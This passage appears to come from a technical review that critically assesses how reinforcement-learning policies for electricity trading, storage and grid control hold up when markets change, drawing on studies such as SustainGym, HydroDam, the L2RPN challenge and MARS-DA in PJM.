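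The experiment is less informative about ramping, the problem that motivated it. Yeh and colleagues plotted the returns as bars on an axis that extends to a loss of 30 million a day. Even if all four turbines swung between their minimum and maximum output every 15 minutes, ramping would add only about 84,000 a day to the loss, so any difference visible on the chart must come mainly from unmet demand and broken limits. Each bar also represents one selected model, so luck in training may explain part of the result.

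### A policy's own fall and its gap to a retrained policy

The gas plant result does not show that wind was harmless to the agents trained without it. Let J₀ and J₃₀₀ be the returns that a policy earns with 0 MW and 300 MW of wind, let π₀ be the policy trained without wind, and let π₃₀₀ be the one trained with it. Two quantities are easy to confuse:

- The policy's own fall is J₀(π₀) − J₃₀₀(π₀).
- Its gap to a policy trained on the new conditions is J₃₀₀(π₃₀₀) − J₃₀₀(π₀).

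Yeh and colleagues measured only the gap, which was negative. They ran every test at 300 MW, so their results don't show how much the performance of the agent trained without wind fell. That agent could have done much worse than before and still have beaten a comparison agent that had learned badly.

The one-megawatt-hour battery's clock rule earned €24 a day before solar growth and lost €46 a day afterwards, a fall of €70. A retrained policy could earn €53 a day after solar growth, as the price rule did, which is €99 more than the clock rule. This gap is larger than the fall because solar growth also created a more profitable trade.

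Suppose instead that many new batteries flatten prices, so the lowest price of the day is €40 at 3 a.m. and the highest is €50 at 1 p.m. The clock rule now earns €5, which is €19 less than before. No other schedule with one purchase and one sale can earn more, so the gap is zero and retraining would not help.

A fall can thus have two causes. The best achievable profit may change, and the policy may end up further from it. If J* is the best achievable return in each environment, then

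J₀(π₀) − J₃₀₀(π₀) = [J*₀ − J*₃₀₀] + [increase in the policy's shortfall from J*].

Only the shortfall measures how poorly the policy suits the new conditions. Researchers rarely know J*, so they estimate it from the performance of a retrained policy, which works only if the retraining went well. In the gas plant experiment with wind, the retraining evidently did not go well, because a policy that had never trained with wind outperformed the retrained one.

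Drawdown depends on the profits a policy actually makes, so the claim about catastrophic drawdowns concerns how far the policy's own profits fall. The gap between the old policy and a retrained one in the new conditions shows whether retraining would have been worthwhile. Measuring both the fall and the gap requires results for the old policy in the old and new conditions, and for a retrained policy in the new conditions. Anyone could collect these results for the gas plant, because the software's documentation page, *CogenEnv*, explains that users can choose the wind capacity in megawatts.

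### Vehicle charging, data centres and buildings

Yeh and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other tasks, always testing in the new conditions.

| Task | Original conditions | New conditions | Agents trained on the new conditions did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | No wind | 300 MW of wind | Worse |
| Data centre | Grid emissions of May 2019 | Grid emissions of May 2021 | About the same |
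| Vehicle charging | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Slightly better, in general |
| Building heating and cooling | June 2004 | January 2003 | Much better |

The size of the change in the data did not predict the size of the performance gap. The pandemic changed when people drove to work, and so when they plugged in their cars. Yeh and colleagues fitted a statistical model of charging sessions to each period. At the California Institute of Technology, one of the sites, a typical session from summer 2021 was about 170 times less likely under the 2019 model than under the 2021 model. Yet training agents on data from the same summer they were tested on helped only slightly. Most of the agents did no better than random actions, so they had little skill to lose when the data changed.

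The data-centre agent caps the computing capacity available each hour to delay flexible jobs until the grid is cleaner. It receives a 24-hour forecast of grid emissions. The forecast changes when the emissions pattern does, so a rule such as "run the jobs in the cleanest hours" still works. This resembles the household battery whose owner knows tomorrow's prices. The simulated jobs also came from May 2019 in both cases, so only the emissions changed.

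The largest gap came from the least structural change, a change of season. The building agents controlled the temperature of a small office in Tucson, Arizona, and those trained in June had no training data from January. A full year of data would have included both months.

SustainGym's battery task would be the most relevant here, but Yeh and colleagues did not run a distribution-shift experiment on it. The task's simulated market also has no renewable generators, so SustainGym does not test a trading policy as wind and solar grow.

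The researchers tried dividing control among several agents in only two tasks, vehicle charging and the gas plant. In both, this gave the best results after the shift among agents trained on the original conditions. The researchers conjecture that this is because each agent trains while the others are still changing their behaviour, and so gets used to an unstable environment.

A simpler explanation is that both tasks divide naturally, with one agent per turbine or charger, which may make them easier to learn. Yeh and colleagues also offer this explanation for the strong results of multi-agent policies in general. Telling the explanations apart would require tests in the original conditions too, to see whether the lead of the multi-agent policies grows after a shift. Other researchers have since used SustainGym to test algorithms designed for robustness.

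### The 2020 power network challenge

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that gave its agents several sets of conditions, whereas SustainGym's agents trained under one. Organizers led by the French transmission operator RTE asked participants to keep a simulated network running for a week, in five-minute steps. A line that carries too much power for too long disconnects, which pushes its load onto other lines and can start a blackout. Agents could redirect power cheaply by changing the connections inside substations, or pay power plants to change their output. They had more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

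For the competition's "adaptability" track, the organizers supplied training data for five generation mixes with 10% to 30% renewables. Participants knew that the test would use other mixes in that range, but not which ones. The test mixes had 17%, 22%, 27% and 32% renewables, so the last was slightly outside the stated range.

The test had 24 week-long scenarios. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 for surviving the week, plus up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs. The top four teams averaged 51.1, 49.3, 49.3 and 42.7, and the fifth averaged 28.0.

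The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, first cut the set of switching actions to 1,000. It then trained a neural network with a few million parameters, partly by evolutionary search, which varies the parameters at random and keeps the variants that perform well. The reward was how long the power network survived. The runner-up's program tried out actions from a list of 200 in a simulator and used no reinforcement learning. A variant of the deep Q-network came third.

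The leading learned agents also checked their proposed actions in a simulator before carrying one out, so the scores are weak evidence about how frozen policies perform alone. The simulator calculated power flows for the current generation mix, which meant an agent could reject a bad action even if its neural network had never trained on that mix.

At least one agent completed each scenario at 17% and 22% renewables. Every agent failed to complete the same seven scenarios, all at 27% or 32%. Marot and colleagues judge that three of these were impossible from the start, because too many lines were already overloaded. They consider the other unfinished scenarios at 32% hard but possible. In those scenarios, the network could not carry enough renewable power away from one particular substation.

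Agents may have failed at a 32% renewable share because they had not trained at that level, but some also failed at 27%, which was inside the training range. A larger renewable share made this network harder to run for any controller. Nobody had training data at 32%, so the failing agents can't be compared with one trained at that share.

The track mainly tested interpolation. An agent trained at 10% and 30% renewables can treat 22% as an intermediate case, and all the mixes used the same network and data generator. By contrast, a trading policy trained before solar growth has no examples from after it, and its designer does not know how much solar will grow. Germany's renewable share in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice the highest share in the track's training data.

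The 2022 edition of the challenge modelled an electricity mix expected for 2050, in which fossil fuels supply less than 3%, according to *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025). An agent that trains and runs in that environment has a harder network to manage, but it is the same network the agent trained on.

### Tests above the training level

Some more recent experiments raise renewable capacity well beyond what the policy trained on, or test the policy across a wide range of capacities. Their headline totals can be misleading. In *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026), emissions from a learned charging policy fall from 104 kg to zero as the wind share rises, and to 66 kg when the added supply is solar. But emissions would fall under almost any charging rule if the electricity became cleaner,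 so judging the policy requires comparing it with another controller in the same conditions.

*Dual-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Scheduling and Multi-Energy Dispatch* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a filling station for electric and hydrogen vehicles, with solar panels, a battery, a hydrogen tank and equipment that turns surplus solar power into hydrogen. One learned policy decides which vehicles to serve first, and another manages the energy. Both trained with solar capacity equal to 62% of peak demand, which is not the share of electricity that solar supplies. Yao and colleagues then froze the policies and changed the solar capacity. The table compares the policies' annual energy cost with that of a fixed-rule controller, averaged over three test years.

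| Solar capacity, % of peak demand | Frozen policies, £ thousand | Fixed rules, £ thousand | Lead of the frozen policies, £ thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,739 | 2,753 | 14 |
| 62 (training level) | 2,648 | 2,686 | 38 |
| 100 | 2,649 | 2,678 | 29 |
| 150 | 2,677 | 2,684 | 7 |

The frozen policies cost only 1.1% more to run with 2.4 times the solar capacity they had trained on. They still beat the fixed rules, but lost most of their lead.

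The total cost also obscures the source of the frozen policies' loss, because 91% of it at the training level is hydrogen bought from a pipeline, which solar affects little. The rest is grid electricity and a charge for wasted solar power. On these two items alone, the frozen policies were £7,000 cheaper than the fixed rules at 62% and £14,000 more expensive at 150%. They bought slightly less from the grid but wasted more solar power. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because some surplus solar power becomes hydrogen and reduces the pipeline bill.

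Yao and colleagues did not retrain the policies at the 150% solar level, so the gap to a retrained policy is unknown. Their annual totals also cannot show a drawdown, which depends on the order of gains and losses. The station paid the same recorded British electricity prices at every solar level. The experiment therefore did not test the structural change in electricity markets, in which adding panels across the whole market changes prices.

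In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to manage batteries, solar panels and flexible demand on a local network, then doubled the solar capacity. Engineers worry that solar output on such networks will push the voltage above its safe limit. In this experiment, the voltage never rose above its level at the substation, even when nobody controlled the devices, so the results do not show whether the agents could have prevented over-voltage.

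Pan and colleagues tested how agents that decide which of 54 power plants to run perform when lines have less capacity. A PPO agent trained only to reduce cost overloaded at least one line in 36% of periods, and in 49% after the researchers cut every line to 85% of its original capacity. For a simple rule that starts the cheapest plants first and involves no learning, the share rose more, from 12% to 34%. Part of the deterioration after a change can therefore come from the conditions, and without a fixed rule for comparison, researchers could wrongly attribute all of it to learning.

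In a third task, five generating companies learned to bid in a small wholesale market. With 5% less wind than before, their combined profit rose by 10%, from £395,000 to £435,000 a day. Companies that always bid the highest allowed price gained 9%, so most of the improvement probably came from scarcer supply. Pan and colleagues did not test these bidders with more wind, which would probably lower prices and reduce their profits.

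## Tests of frozen policies on later market data

Price records from later years reflect every change that really happened, not only the changes somebody programmed into a simulator. To use these records, a researcher trains a policy on the early part, freezes the policy and runs it on the rest. If the policy does badly, the cause is hard to identify, because many things changed at once and nobody can rerun the period with one of them removed.

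A policy trained on Belgian market data from before 2012 and tested on data up to 2025 faces several large changes in one test. In 2007, pumped storage, hydropower and renewables together generated 7% of Belgium's electricity, according to IRCEL-CELINE, its interregional environment agency. By 2025 the renewable share was about 34%, according to preliminary figures in Belga News Agency's *Renewable sources supply nearly as much power as nuclear plants in Belgium*. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* counts 519 hours with negative prices in Belgium that year, up from 404 in 2024. During this period, Europe also went through a gas crisis. ACER (2026), the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, dates the first tight supplies of liquefied gas to July 2021, and gas prices did not fall back below €30 per MWh until May 2023.

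### Fourteen years of Belgian prices

Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026), in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran that test on HydroDam, a simulated pumped-storage plant. The plant pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. Its upper reservoir holds 100,000 cubic metres of water at a height of 30 metres, enough to store about 8.2 MWh. Each hour, the policy pumps at full rate, releases at full rate or waits. Filling the empty reservoir takes just under six hours. The pump is 80% efficient and the generator 90%, so the plant gets back 72% of the electricity it buys. Electricity bought at €40 therefore has to sell for more than about €56 to make a profit.

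Policies were trained on Belgian day-ahead prices from 2007–2009 and validated on prices from 2010–2011. The chosen versions were then frozen and run on prices from 2012–2025. From 2007 to 2011, the price never fell below €0.01 per MWh. In the test years, it fell as low as −€500, and its standard deviation was €72, compared with €28 in the validation years.

Each score is a percentage of the optimal profit, the most that a trader who knew every price in advance could have earned with the same plant. Klicks and colleagues calculated this profit exactly by working backwards from the last hour through the 17 water levels that the plant can reach. No real trader could earn this much, but using a percentage makes scores comparable between periods with large and small price differences.

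The plant, the learning algorithm and the training procedure stayed the same throughout. Only the inputs changed. Every version of the policy saw the water level, and its market inputs came from one or more of three families:

- *Absolute* inputs give the current price on a scale fixed by the training years, the hour of the day, the day of the week and whether it is a weekend.
- *Relative* inputs compare the present with the recent past. They include the number of standard deviations between the current price and its average over the past day or week, and whether this hour of the day has lately been an expensive one.
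- *Forecast* inputs give predicted prices for the next 24 hours, from five models fitted to the training years, along with a measure of how much the five disagree.

For comparison, Klicks and colleagues ran a simple rule with no neural network. The rule is to pump when the current price is at or below the 16th percentile of the past 34 hours of prices, and to release when it is at or above the 68th. They chose these three numbers on the training data and did not change them afterward.

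| Inputs | Training, 2007–2009 | Validation, 2010–2011 | Test, 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 75.3% | 78.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |
| Relative | 41.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Forecast | 65.2% | 54.9% | 33.4% | 26.8% |
| Absolute and relative | 86.8% | 81.5% | 49.9% | 39.8% |
| Absolute and forecast | 88.1% | 84.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| Relative and forecast | 70.5% | 63.5% | 42.1% | 33.3% |
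| All three | 89.4% | 85.3% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| Simple rule | 50.9% | 49.7% | 37.4% | 29.2% |

A policy with absolute inputs can combine the clock rule and the price rule from the one-megawatt-hour battery example, so both solar growth and a fuel crisis can hurt it. The policy that captured 78.9% of the optimal profit in validation captured 28.8% in the test, less than the simple rule did.

Relative inputs on their own gave the worst results, although they should adapt to both changes. Klicks and colleagues suggest that these inputs leave out how much money is at stake. Suppose prices average €100 per MWh, and the plant buys at one standard deviation below the average and sells at one above. If the standard deviation is €3, it pays €97 and gets back 72% of €103, or €74. If the standard deviation is €60, it pays €40 and gets back €115. The plant loses money in the first case and makes money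 in the second, but the price scores are the same in both.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The relative family also included the ratio of the current price to its moving average, which does distinguish the two trades, and a score much like the one the simple rule uses. A policy that followed that score alone should have come close to the rule's 50.9% in the training years. The learned policy reached only 41.8% in those years, so it had learned badly before the market changed. One possible reason is that the rewards were in euros. The same relative inputs could precede a gain of €5 or €200, which makes the value of an action hard to estimate.

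Adding absolute inputs largely solves this problem, because the inputs then indicate both whether it is a good time to trade and whether the price difference covers the plant's losses. Adding forecasts has a similar effect, partly because the forecasting models used recent relative prices. The forecasts' average error rose from €5.58 per MWh in validation to €15.22 in the test, but prices also varied about 2.6 times as much.

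### Why the validation score misled

Anyone choosing a policy in 2011 from validation scores would have preferred absolute inputs alone (78.9%) to relative and forecast inputs together (63.5%) or the simple rule (49.7%), but absolute inputs came last of the three in the test. Adding relative inputs to the absolute ones raised the validation score by only 2.6 points but the test score by 21.1 points. A developer who looked only at validation could reasonably have left the relative inputs out to keep the policy simple.

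The validation years were later than the training years, as good practice requires, but they belonged to the same regime and were somewhat calmer. The policy with absolute inputs scored higher on them than on the training data. Still, the policy with all three families ranked first in both validation and the test.

The simple rule also did worse, losing 12.3 points, which suggests that the later market was harder to trade for anyone without knowledge of future prices. That probably explains part of the best learned policy's fall from 85.3% to 55.6%, but its lead over the rule also shrank, from 35.6 points to 18.2.

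A policy can also earn a smaller percentage of the optimum and still make more money. If the profit available per year rose by more than 53% between validation and test, the policy with all three families earned more euros per year in the test than in validation. A rise that large is plausible given how much price variation increased. The policy with absolute inputs would have needed the available profit to grow 2.7-fold to earn as much as it did in validation.

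### The same policies in 39 other zones

Klicks and colleagues also ran the frozen policies on 39 other European price zones, most of them with 11 years of data. The policy with all three input families beat the simple rule on average in 38 of the 39 zones. The policy with absolute inputs beat it in one and lost money in 17. Because cumulative profit starts at zero, this policy, which had no fallback, had a drawdown at least as large as its final loss in each of those 17 zones. However, an owner would not be very surprised that a policy trained on Belgian prices from 2007–2009 traded badly in Calabria.

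The hardest zones were in Norway and northern Sweden. The simple rule lost money in all five Norwegian zones, and the policy with all three families failed to make money in three of them. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, so its renewable share is among the highest in Europe. But its prices vary little within a day, and a plant that loses 28% of its energy on every round trip needs large price differences. Solar output follows the sun, while hydropower operators can store water behind a dam, so the two affect a storage trader very differently even at the same share of supply.

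### A battery in New York during the pandemic

In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) tested a shorter and sharper change. They trained PPO policies for a simulated 10 MWh battery on New York prices from 2018–2019, with some artificial disturbances added, and used data from January 2020 to choose among the saved versions. The first test period ran from 1 February to 21 March 2020, just before the state's lockdown order took effect. The second ran from 1 April to 7 June, during the lockdown, when the average 24-hour price spread was only 27.8% of its level in the training years.

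Batteries wear out with use, so Chen and colleagues charged every controller $10 for each megawatt-hour that passed through the battery. They compared PPO with model predictive control (MPC), which every hour uses a forecast to work out the best plan for the next 24 hours and carries out only the first step. One version of MPC included the wear charge in its plans and another left it out. PPO and both versions of MPC received the same forecasts. The table shows average profit per two-week window after the wear charge, and the last column shows income before it.

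| Controller | Profit before lockdown | Profit during lockdown | Energy moved during lockdown, MWh | Income before wear, lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $30.59 | $18.04 | 2.18 | $40 |
| Cost-aware MPC | $36.77 | $22.94 | 2.71 | $50 |
| Cost-blind MPC | −$400.11 | −$685.51 | 77.14 | $86 |
| Threshold rule | −$244.98 | −$258.60 | 33.46 | $76 |

The frozen PPO policy stayed profitable, but its profit fell by 41%. Cost-aware MPC's profit fell by 38%, although it has no trained policy that could go out of date, so most of PPO's fall probably came from the smaller price differences, which left less to earn. PPO trailed cost-aware MPC before the lockdown too. The $4.89 gap during the lockdown is smaller than the $10.33 standard deviation across the five PPO training runs, so their ranking is uncertain.

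PPO avoided losses mainly by hardly trading. In two weeks it moved energy equal to about a fifth of the battery's capacity, and its $18 profit was trivial for a battery of this size. Two safeguards that Chen and colleagues built around it also helped. One blocked actions the battery could not physically carry out, and the other advised against trades whose forecast margin did not cover the wear. The second safeguard changed only 185 of 33,600 decisions in the lockdown tests, each time to doing nothing, and raised the average profit from $16.45 to $18.04. Without any safeguards, the policy made $13.00 but sometimes changed the battery's power faster than its limits allowed.

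Cost-blind MPC, a controller that made a new plan every hour, had the largest losses. It had the highest income in the table before wear, but lost money because its objective left out the cost of wear. It was already losing $400 per window before the lockdown, so the change in the market only increased the losses from an existing fault.

PPO depended more on forecast quality than MPC did. In separate one-week tests, Chen and colleagues replaced forecasts based on daily and weekly patterns with forecasts that assumed no change from the latest values. PPO's profit during the lockdown fell from about $18 to $8.91 a week, while cost-aware MPC's fell from $22.74 to $16.71.

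The pandemic is a poor proxy for renewable growth because it reduced price differences for a few months, whereas solar growth is lasting and usually widens the difference between midday and evening prices. The New York result is more relevant to a market where many other batteries have already flattened prices, because a policy that stays idle at the right times is valuable there.

### When the reward teaches a policy to do nothing

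A policy can also become idle when trading would have been profitable. In their study of solar trading in Denmark and Sweden, Abate and colleagues trace this problem to a reward common in earlier work. That reward counts all the money a plant earns from same-day trading and from settling any remaining difference between promised and actual output at the imbalance price.

Suppose the plant produces 2 MWh more than it promised and the imbalance price is €200. If it does nothing, it receives €400. If it sells 1 MWh of the surplus beforehand at €210, it receives €410. On a cloudier day it might produce 2 MWh too little and pay €400. The trade adds only €10, but the reward varies by hundreds of euros with the weather. The training algorithm has to detect that small effect within the noise, and in practice the policies drifted towards not trading. Abate and colleagues call this the "sell trap".

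To correct it, they subtract what the plant would have received without trading. Let e₀ be the imbalance without any trades, q the amount the plant sells and P the imbalance price. The imbalance after trading is e₀ − q, so the settlement pays

P(e₀ − q) = Pe₀ − Pq.

The policy cannot influence Pe₀, so the corrected reward leaves it out and keeps −Pq and the income from the trade. In the example, selling one megawatt-hour now earns 210 − 200 = €10, and doing nothing earns zero whatever the weather. Abate and colleagues prove that this does not change the best policy, because the subtracted amount does not depend on what the policy does. Their full reward also penalizes large imbalances, and they treat that term the same way. The variance of the reward falls by a factor of about a thousand.

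This is a failure of training that would occur even if the market never changed. But it depends on the market regime, because the noise grows with the imbalance price. Average Nordic imbalance prices exceeded €200 per MWh at the height of the energy crisis and were about €40 in 2024. The same code could therefore produce an active policy when trained on data from calm years and an idle one when trained on data from the crisis. Abate and colleagues do not report profits for policies trained with the uncorrected reward, so the error's effect on profit is unknown.

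In the walk-forward test, which covered four half-year periods from January 2023 to December 2024, the policy with the corrected reward saved a 10-megawatt plant an average of €19,900 a year compared with not trading, about a fifth of what perfect foresight would have saved. The gain was close to zero in eastern Denmark in early 2023, when the policy had just been trained on the crisis years. In central Sweden in early 2024, the policy typically did worse than not trading. After a reform of reserve procurement, buyers' best bids had for a time exceeded sellers' best offers, a situation the training simulation did not include.

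A simple rule that ignores prices and trades the full change in the solar forecast saved more on average than the reinforcement learning policy, €29,400 a year, but its results varied much more. A policy fitted to copy the best possible trades of the training years did well only in periods that resembled those years, and the standard deviation of its results across periods was more than €100,000 a year.

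### Measuring how far the market has moved

A later study, *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026), measured the change in the market between training and test. Its trader owns a 7.2-megawatt wind farm in western Denmark or Germany. If the trader expects the balancing price to be lower than the day-ahead price, it can profit by promising more electricity than its forecast output and buying the difference later. If it expects the balancing price to be higher, it can profit by promising less. The system predicts which price will be higher and bids the forecast output when the prediction is uncertain. The walk-forward test used about five months of training data and 22 one-week test periods.

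They measure change with a Wasserstein distance, which, unlike total variation, reflects how far the training data would have to move to match the test week's data. Most of the large gains over bidding the forecast came in weeks with little change. As the change grew, the gains shrank, and in the worst weeks some became losses. In one Danish week with much more change than the weeks around it, the wind farm earned roughly 100% less than it would have by bidding the forecast, or almost nothing.

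These results describe ordinary weekly variation within a single regime. The pattern of balancing prices in western Denmark changed in March 2025, when a new method of activating reserves came in. Heiser and colleagues used only data from after that date, so none of their tests spans the change. The change also came from a market rule rather than additional wind farms.

Heiser and colleagues also compared the system with a single linear policy used throughout, for a wind farm combined with equipment that makes hydrogen. The system, which could fall back on the forecast, earned 4% more on average, but its average result in the worst 5% of hours, known as the conditional value at risk or CVaR, was 51% lower. The fallback didn't make the system safer overall, because the system took larger positions whenever its confidence was high enough for it to trade.

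### Inputs that predict returns and still do harm

More inputs made a policy more robust in HydroDam, but they seem to have made a stock-trading policy less robust in *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026). A language model turned each day's news and company filings into scores for things like how positive the news was, how much it mattered and whether the sources conflicted. A separate PPO policy used these scores and recent prices to trade the shares of 20 large American companies and an index fund. Yang trained the policy on data from 2023–2024, then tested it on the first half of 2025, when news about tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half.

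During the training years, some of these inputs predicted which shares would do better over the next five days. The average rank correlation with returns was 0.040 for conflicting sources and 0.029 for importance. Both correlations are weak, but a trader who makes many bets can profit from weak correlations.

In the first half of 2025, the policy that used only prices had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.010, and the one that also used the news had −0.411. Adding the news also increased the average maximum drawdown from 34.9% to 42.1%. In the second half, the policy with the news did better, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.001 compared with 0.809 for prices alone. Adding general economic indicators, such as interest rates and expected market volatility, made almost no difference during the shock but gave the highest average Sharpe ratio of the policies afterwards, 1.099. Holding the index fund had a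 higher ratio in the second half, at 1.756.

None of the differences in the first half was statistically significant. Yang trained each version five times, and the Sharpe ratios of the price-only policy had a standard deviation of 0.618 across those runs. The inputs may also have stopped predicting returns by then. Yang chose the language model's instructions using data from January 2025, and in a check on February the correlation with returns was already slightly negative. If so, the policy's fixed parameters would have kept responding to a signal that no longer predicted returns.

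This may explain why extra inputs helped in one study and not in the other. HydroDam's relative inputs are calculated from the latest prices, so they still show when electricity is cheap after the price level changes, and buying then is still a good response. But the right response to alarming company news may well differ between a calm market and one in which tariffs move all shares together.

### Separating renewables from other causes

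Of the test periods in these studies, only HydroDam's includes a large, lasting rise in wind and solar power, but it also includes the gas crisis. Yearly results would help separate their effects. If the policy with absolute inputs lost most of its performance in 2021–2022, fuel prices would be the likelier cause, and if it did worst in 2024–2025, solar power would be. Klicks and colleagues give only one score for all 14 years. Their zone results do not separate the effects either, because the policy with absolute inputs captured similar shares of the optimal profit in the Netherlands (20.3%), which has a great deal of solar power, and in France (19.6%), which relies mainly on nuclear plants.

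For a stronger test, researchers could train one policy on old prices and another on recent ones, then run both over the same years in zones where solar power grew quickly and zones where it grew slowly. The gas crisis affected all of these zones to some degree, so a larger gap between the two policies in the fast-growth zones would be evidence that solar growth made the old policy obsolete. Klicks and colleagues mention retraining on recent years as a natural next step.

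These studies are more informative about policy design than about renewables. In Belgium, frozen policies that shared an algorithm and training data and differed only in their inputs kept between about a third and two-thirds of their validation score. That range is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on a single policy itself causes failure. However, none of the electricity studies reports a maximum drawdown, so they cannot be used to determine how deep the losses became along the way. The claim about catastrophic drawdowns rests more directly on a study of bidding in PJM, the largest American power market.

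## The PJM bidding study and its claim about single-policy agents

PJM runs the wholesale power market for 13 American states and Washington, D.C. In *MARS-DA*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained several bidding agents on PJM prices and tested them on later years. In the more recent test, every agent except the researchers' own fell more than 55% below its peak at some point. The researchers conclude that regime shifts bring risks that are "catastrophic for single-policy agents", and that their system, which blends two policies, avoids those risks.

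### A gas plant that sells in two markets

The simulated plant burns gas and has a capacity of 100 MW. For each hour, the agent chooses α, the share of output to sell in the day-ahead market, and the rest goes to the real-time market. If the two prices are P_DA and P_RT and fuel costs C per megawatt-hour, the hourly profit before start-up costs and penalties is

π = 100 × [αP_DA + (1 − α)P_RT − C].

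Suppose fuel costs $25, the day-ahead price is $40 and the real-time price turns out to be $30. Selling everything day-ahead earns $1,500, and selling everything in real time earns $500. If the real-time price is $200 instead, selling day-ahead still earns $1,500, but selling in real time earns $17,500.

The two quantities always add up to 100 MW, so the agent cannot choose how much to generate. When both prices are below the fuel cost, the owner of a real gas plant would stop generating, but the simulated plant loses money whatever the split. The agent has no action that shuts the plant down. The simulator may do so by some rule of its own, since it tracks whether the plant is on and charges for starting it.

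The agents trained on about 35,000 hours of data from 2018–2021. The first test covers 2022, and the second covers about 9,500 hours from September 2024 to September 2025. Chen and colleagues chose the second period to test the agents on recent structural changes that the training data lacked, such as increased renewable penetration.

### Two specialists and a controller

MARS-DA adapts an earlier system for managing investment portfolios. It first trains two PPO policies with opposite rewards. The "safe" agent receives

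πα − λ|π|(1 − α),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for using the real-time market. If the profit is $1,000 and λ is 1, the reward is 1,000 for selling everything day-ahead, zero for an even split and −1,000 for selling everything in real time. The "speculator" has the same reward with the two markets exchanged.

The researchers then freeze both agents and train a controller, also with PPO. The controller observes market conditions and gives the two agents weights that add up to 1. If the safe agent proposes selling 90% day-ahead and has a weight of 0.75, and the speculator proposes 10% and has a weight of 0.25, the plant sells 70% day-ahead.

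This design may be closer to a single policy than it looks. The specialists' rewards push them towards fixed proposals of 100% and 0%. If they reached those extremes, the blended share would equal the weight on the safe agent, so the controller would be setting α by itself, as an ordinary PPO policy does. The specialists would contribute more only if their proposals varied with the market, and the published results do not show how much they vary.

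### The case for MARS-DA

Chen and colleagues compared MARS-DA with four other methods, averaging results over ten runs. Three are single learned policies: plain PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC, an algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour), and a version of PPO that optimizes CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes. The fourth, RollingOpt, is a form of MPC that involves no learning and uses the average price of the past 24 hours as its forecast.

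| Method | Profit, 2022 | Sharpe ratio, 2022 | Maximum drawdown, 2022 | Profit, 2024–25 | Sharpe ratio, 2024–25 | Maximum drawdown, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-DA | $60.1M | 0.978 | 2.84% | $4.45M | 0.270 | 8.12% |
| CVaR-PPO | $61.5M | 0.697 | 3.99% | $2.86M | 0.248 | 55.91% |
| SAC | $62.4M | 0.424 | 3.15% | $1.70M | 0.126 | 55.48% |
| PPO | $67.6M | 0.545 | 6.77% | $1.46M | 0.183 | 60.18% |
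| RollingOpt | $60.7M | 0.646 | 36.78% | $1.15M | 0.145 | 61.63% |

In the second period, MARS-DA had the highest profit and Sharpe ratio and by far the smallest drawdown. It ran the same plant at the same prices as the others, so a bad market cannot by itself explain their drawdowns. Three different learning algorithms had drawdowns of similar size, so a quirk of one algorithm is an unlikely cause. MARS-DA earned 11% less than plain PPO in 2022 but three times as much in the second period. An owner who expected the market to change could reasonably accept that tradeoff.

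### What the other methods had in common

RollingOpt had the deepest drawdown in both periods. It has no parameters fitted to 2018–2021 prices, so outdated training cannot explain the drawdown. It may be a poor controller, because its forecast, yesterday's average price, is crude. But a drawdown of about 60% could still arise in this simulation without a learned policy.

Profit also fell for every method, by 93% for MARS-DA and by 95–98% for the others, even though the second test was slightly longer. MARS-DA differed from the others mainly in how steadily it earned its remaining profit.

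CVaR-PPO, a single learned policy, came close to MARS-DA on the Sharpe ratio. Under the formula for drawdown with positive drift, a difference that small would make its drawdown only about a fifth larger relative to its total profit. The reported drawdown is seven times larger. Its bad hours may have come in a row, which the Sharpe ratio does not capture, or the gap may come from how the percentage was calculated.

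### Percentages and dollars

Every method made money in the second period, so none of the drawdowns wiped out a plant's profit for the whole period. Chen and colleagues describe drawdown as a decline from the peak of a "portfolio" but give no starting capital for the plant. If the peak is cumulative profit alone, a plant that loses $60,000 after earning $100,000 in the first few days has a drawdown of 60%, the same as a plant that loses $1.8 million after earning $3 million.

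The 2022 results suggest that the peaks may have been small. CVaR-PPO's drawdown that year spiked above $30,000 to $50,000 and reached a maximum of 3.99%. If the largest fall was about $50,000, the peak before it was about $1.25 million, which the plant would have earned in roughly the first week of January.

Lower profit also raises percentage drawdown, which is measured against peak profit. PPO's total profit was 46 times smaller in the second period than in 2022, while its percentage drawdown was nine times larger. If its peak profit fell in proportion to its total profit, its largest dollar loss was about five times smaller. Checking this would require the dates and dollar amounts of the drawdowns.

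The simulation also leaves out capacity payments, which PJM plants receive for being available. Monitoring Analytics' *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025) gives an average price of $296.56 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2025. For 100 MW, that is about $900,000 a month before PJM's deduction for expected unavailability. Including that income would reduce the percentage drawdown from the same trading losses in the last months of the test.

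### Simulated profits and real ones

The 2022 profits look too high. The average real-time price that year was $80.14 per MWh, a PJM record (Monitoring Analytics, *2022 State of the Market Report for PJM*, 2023). A 100 MW plant that sold its full output at that price all year would take in about $70.2 million. MARS-DA's profit was 86% of that revenue and PPO's was 96%, leaving very little to pay for gas.

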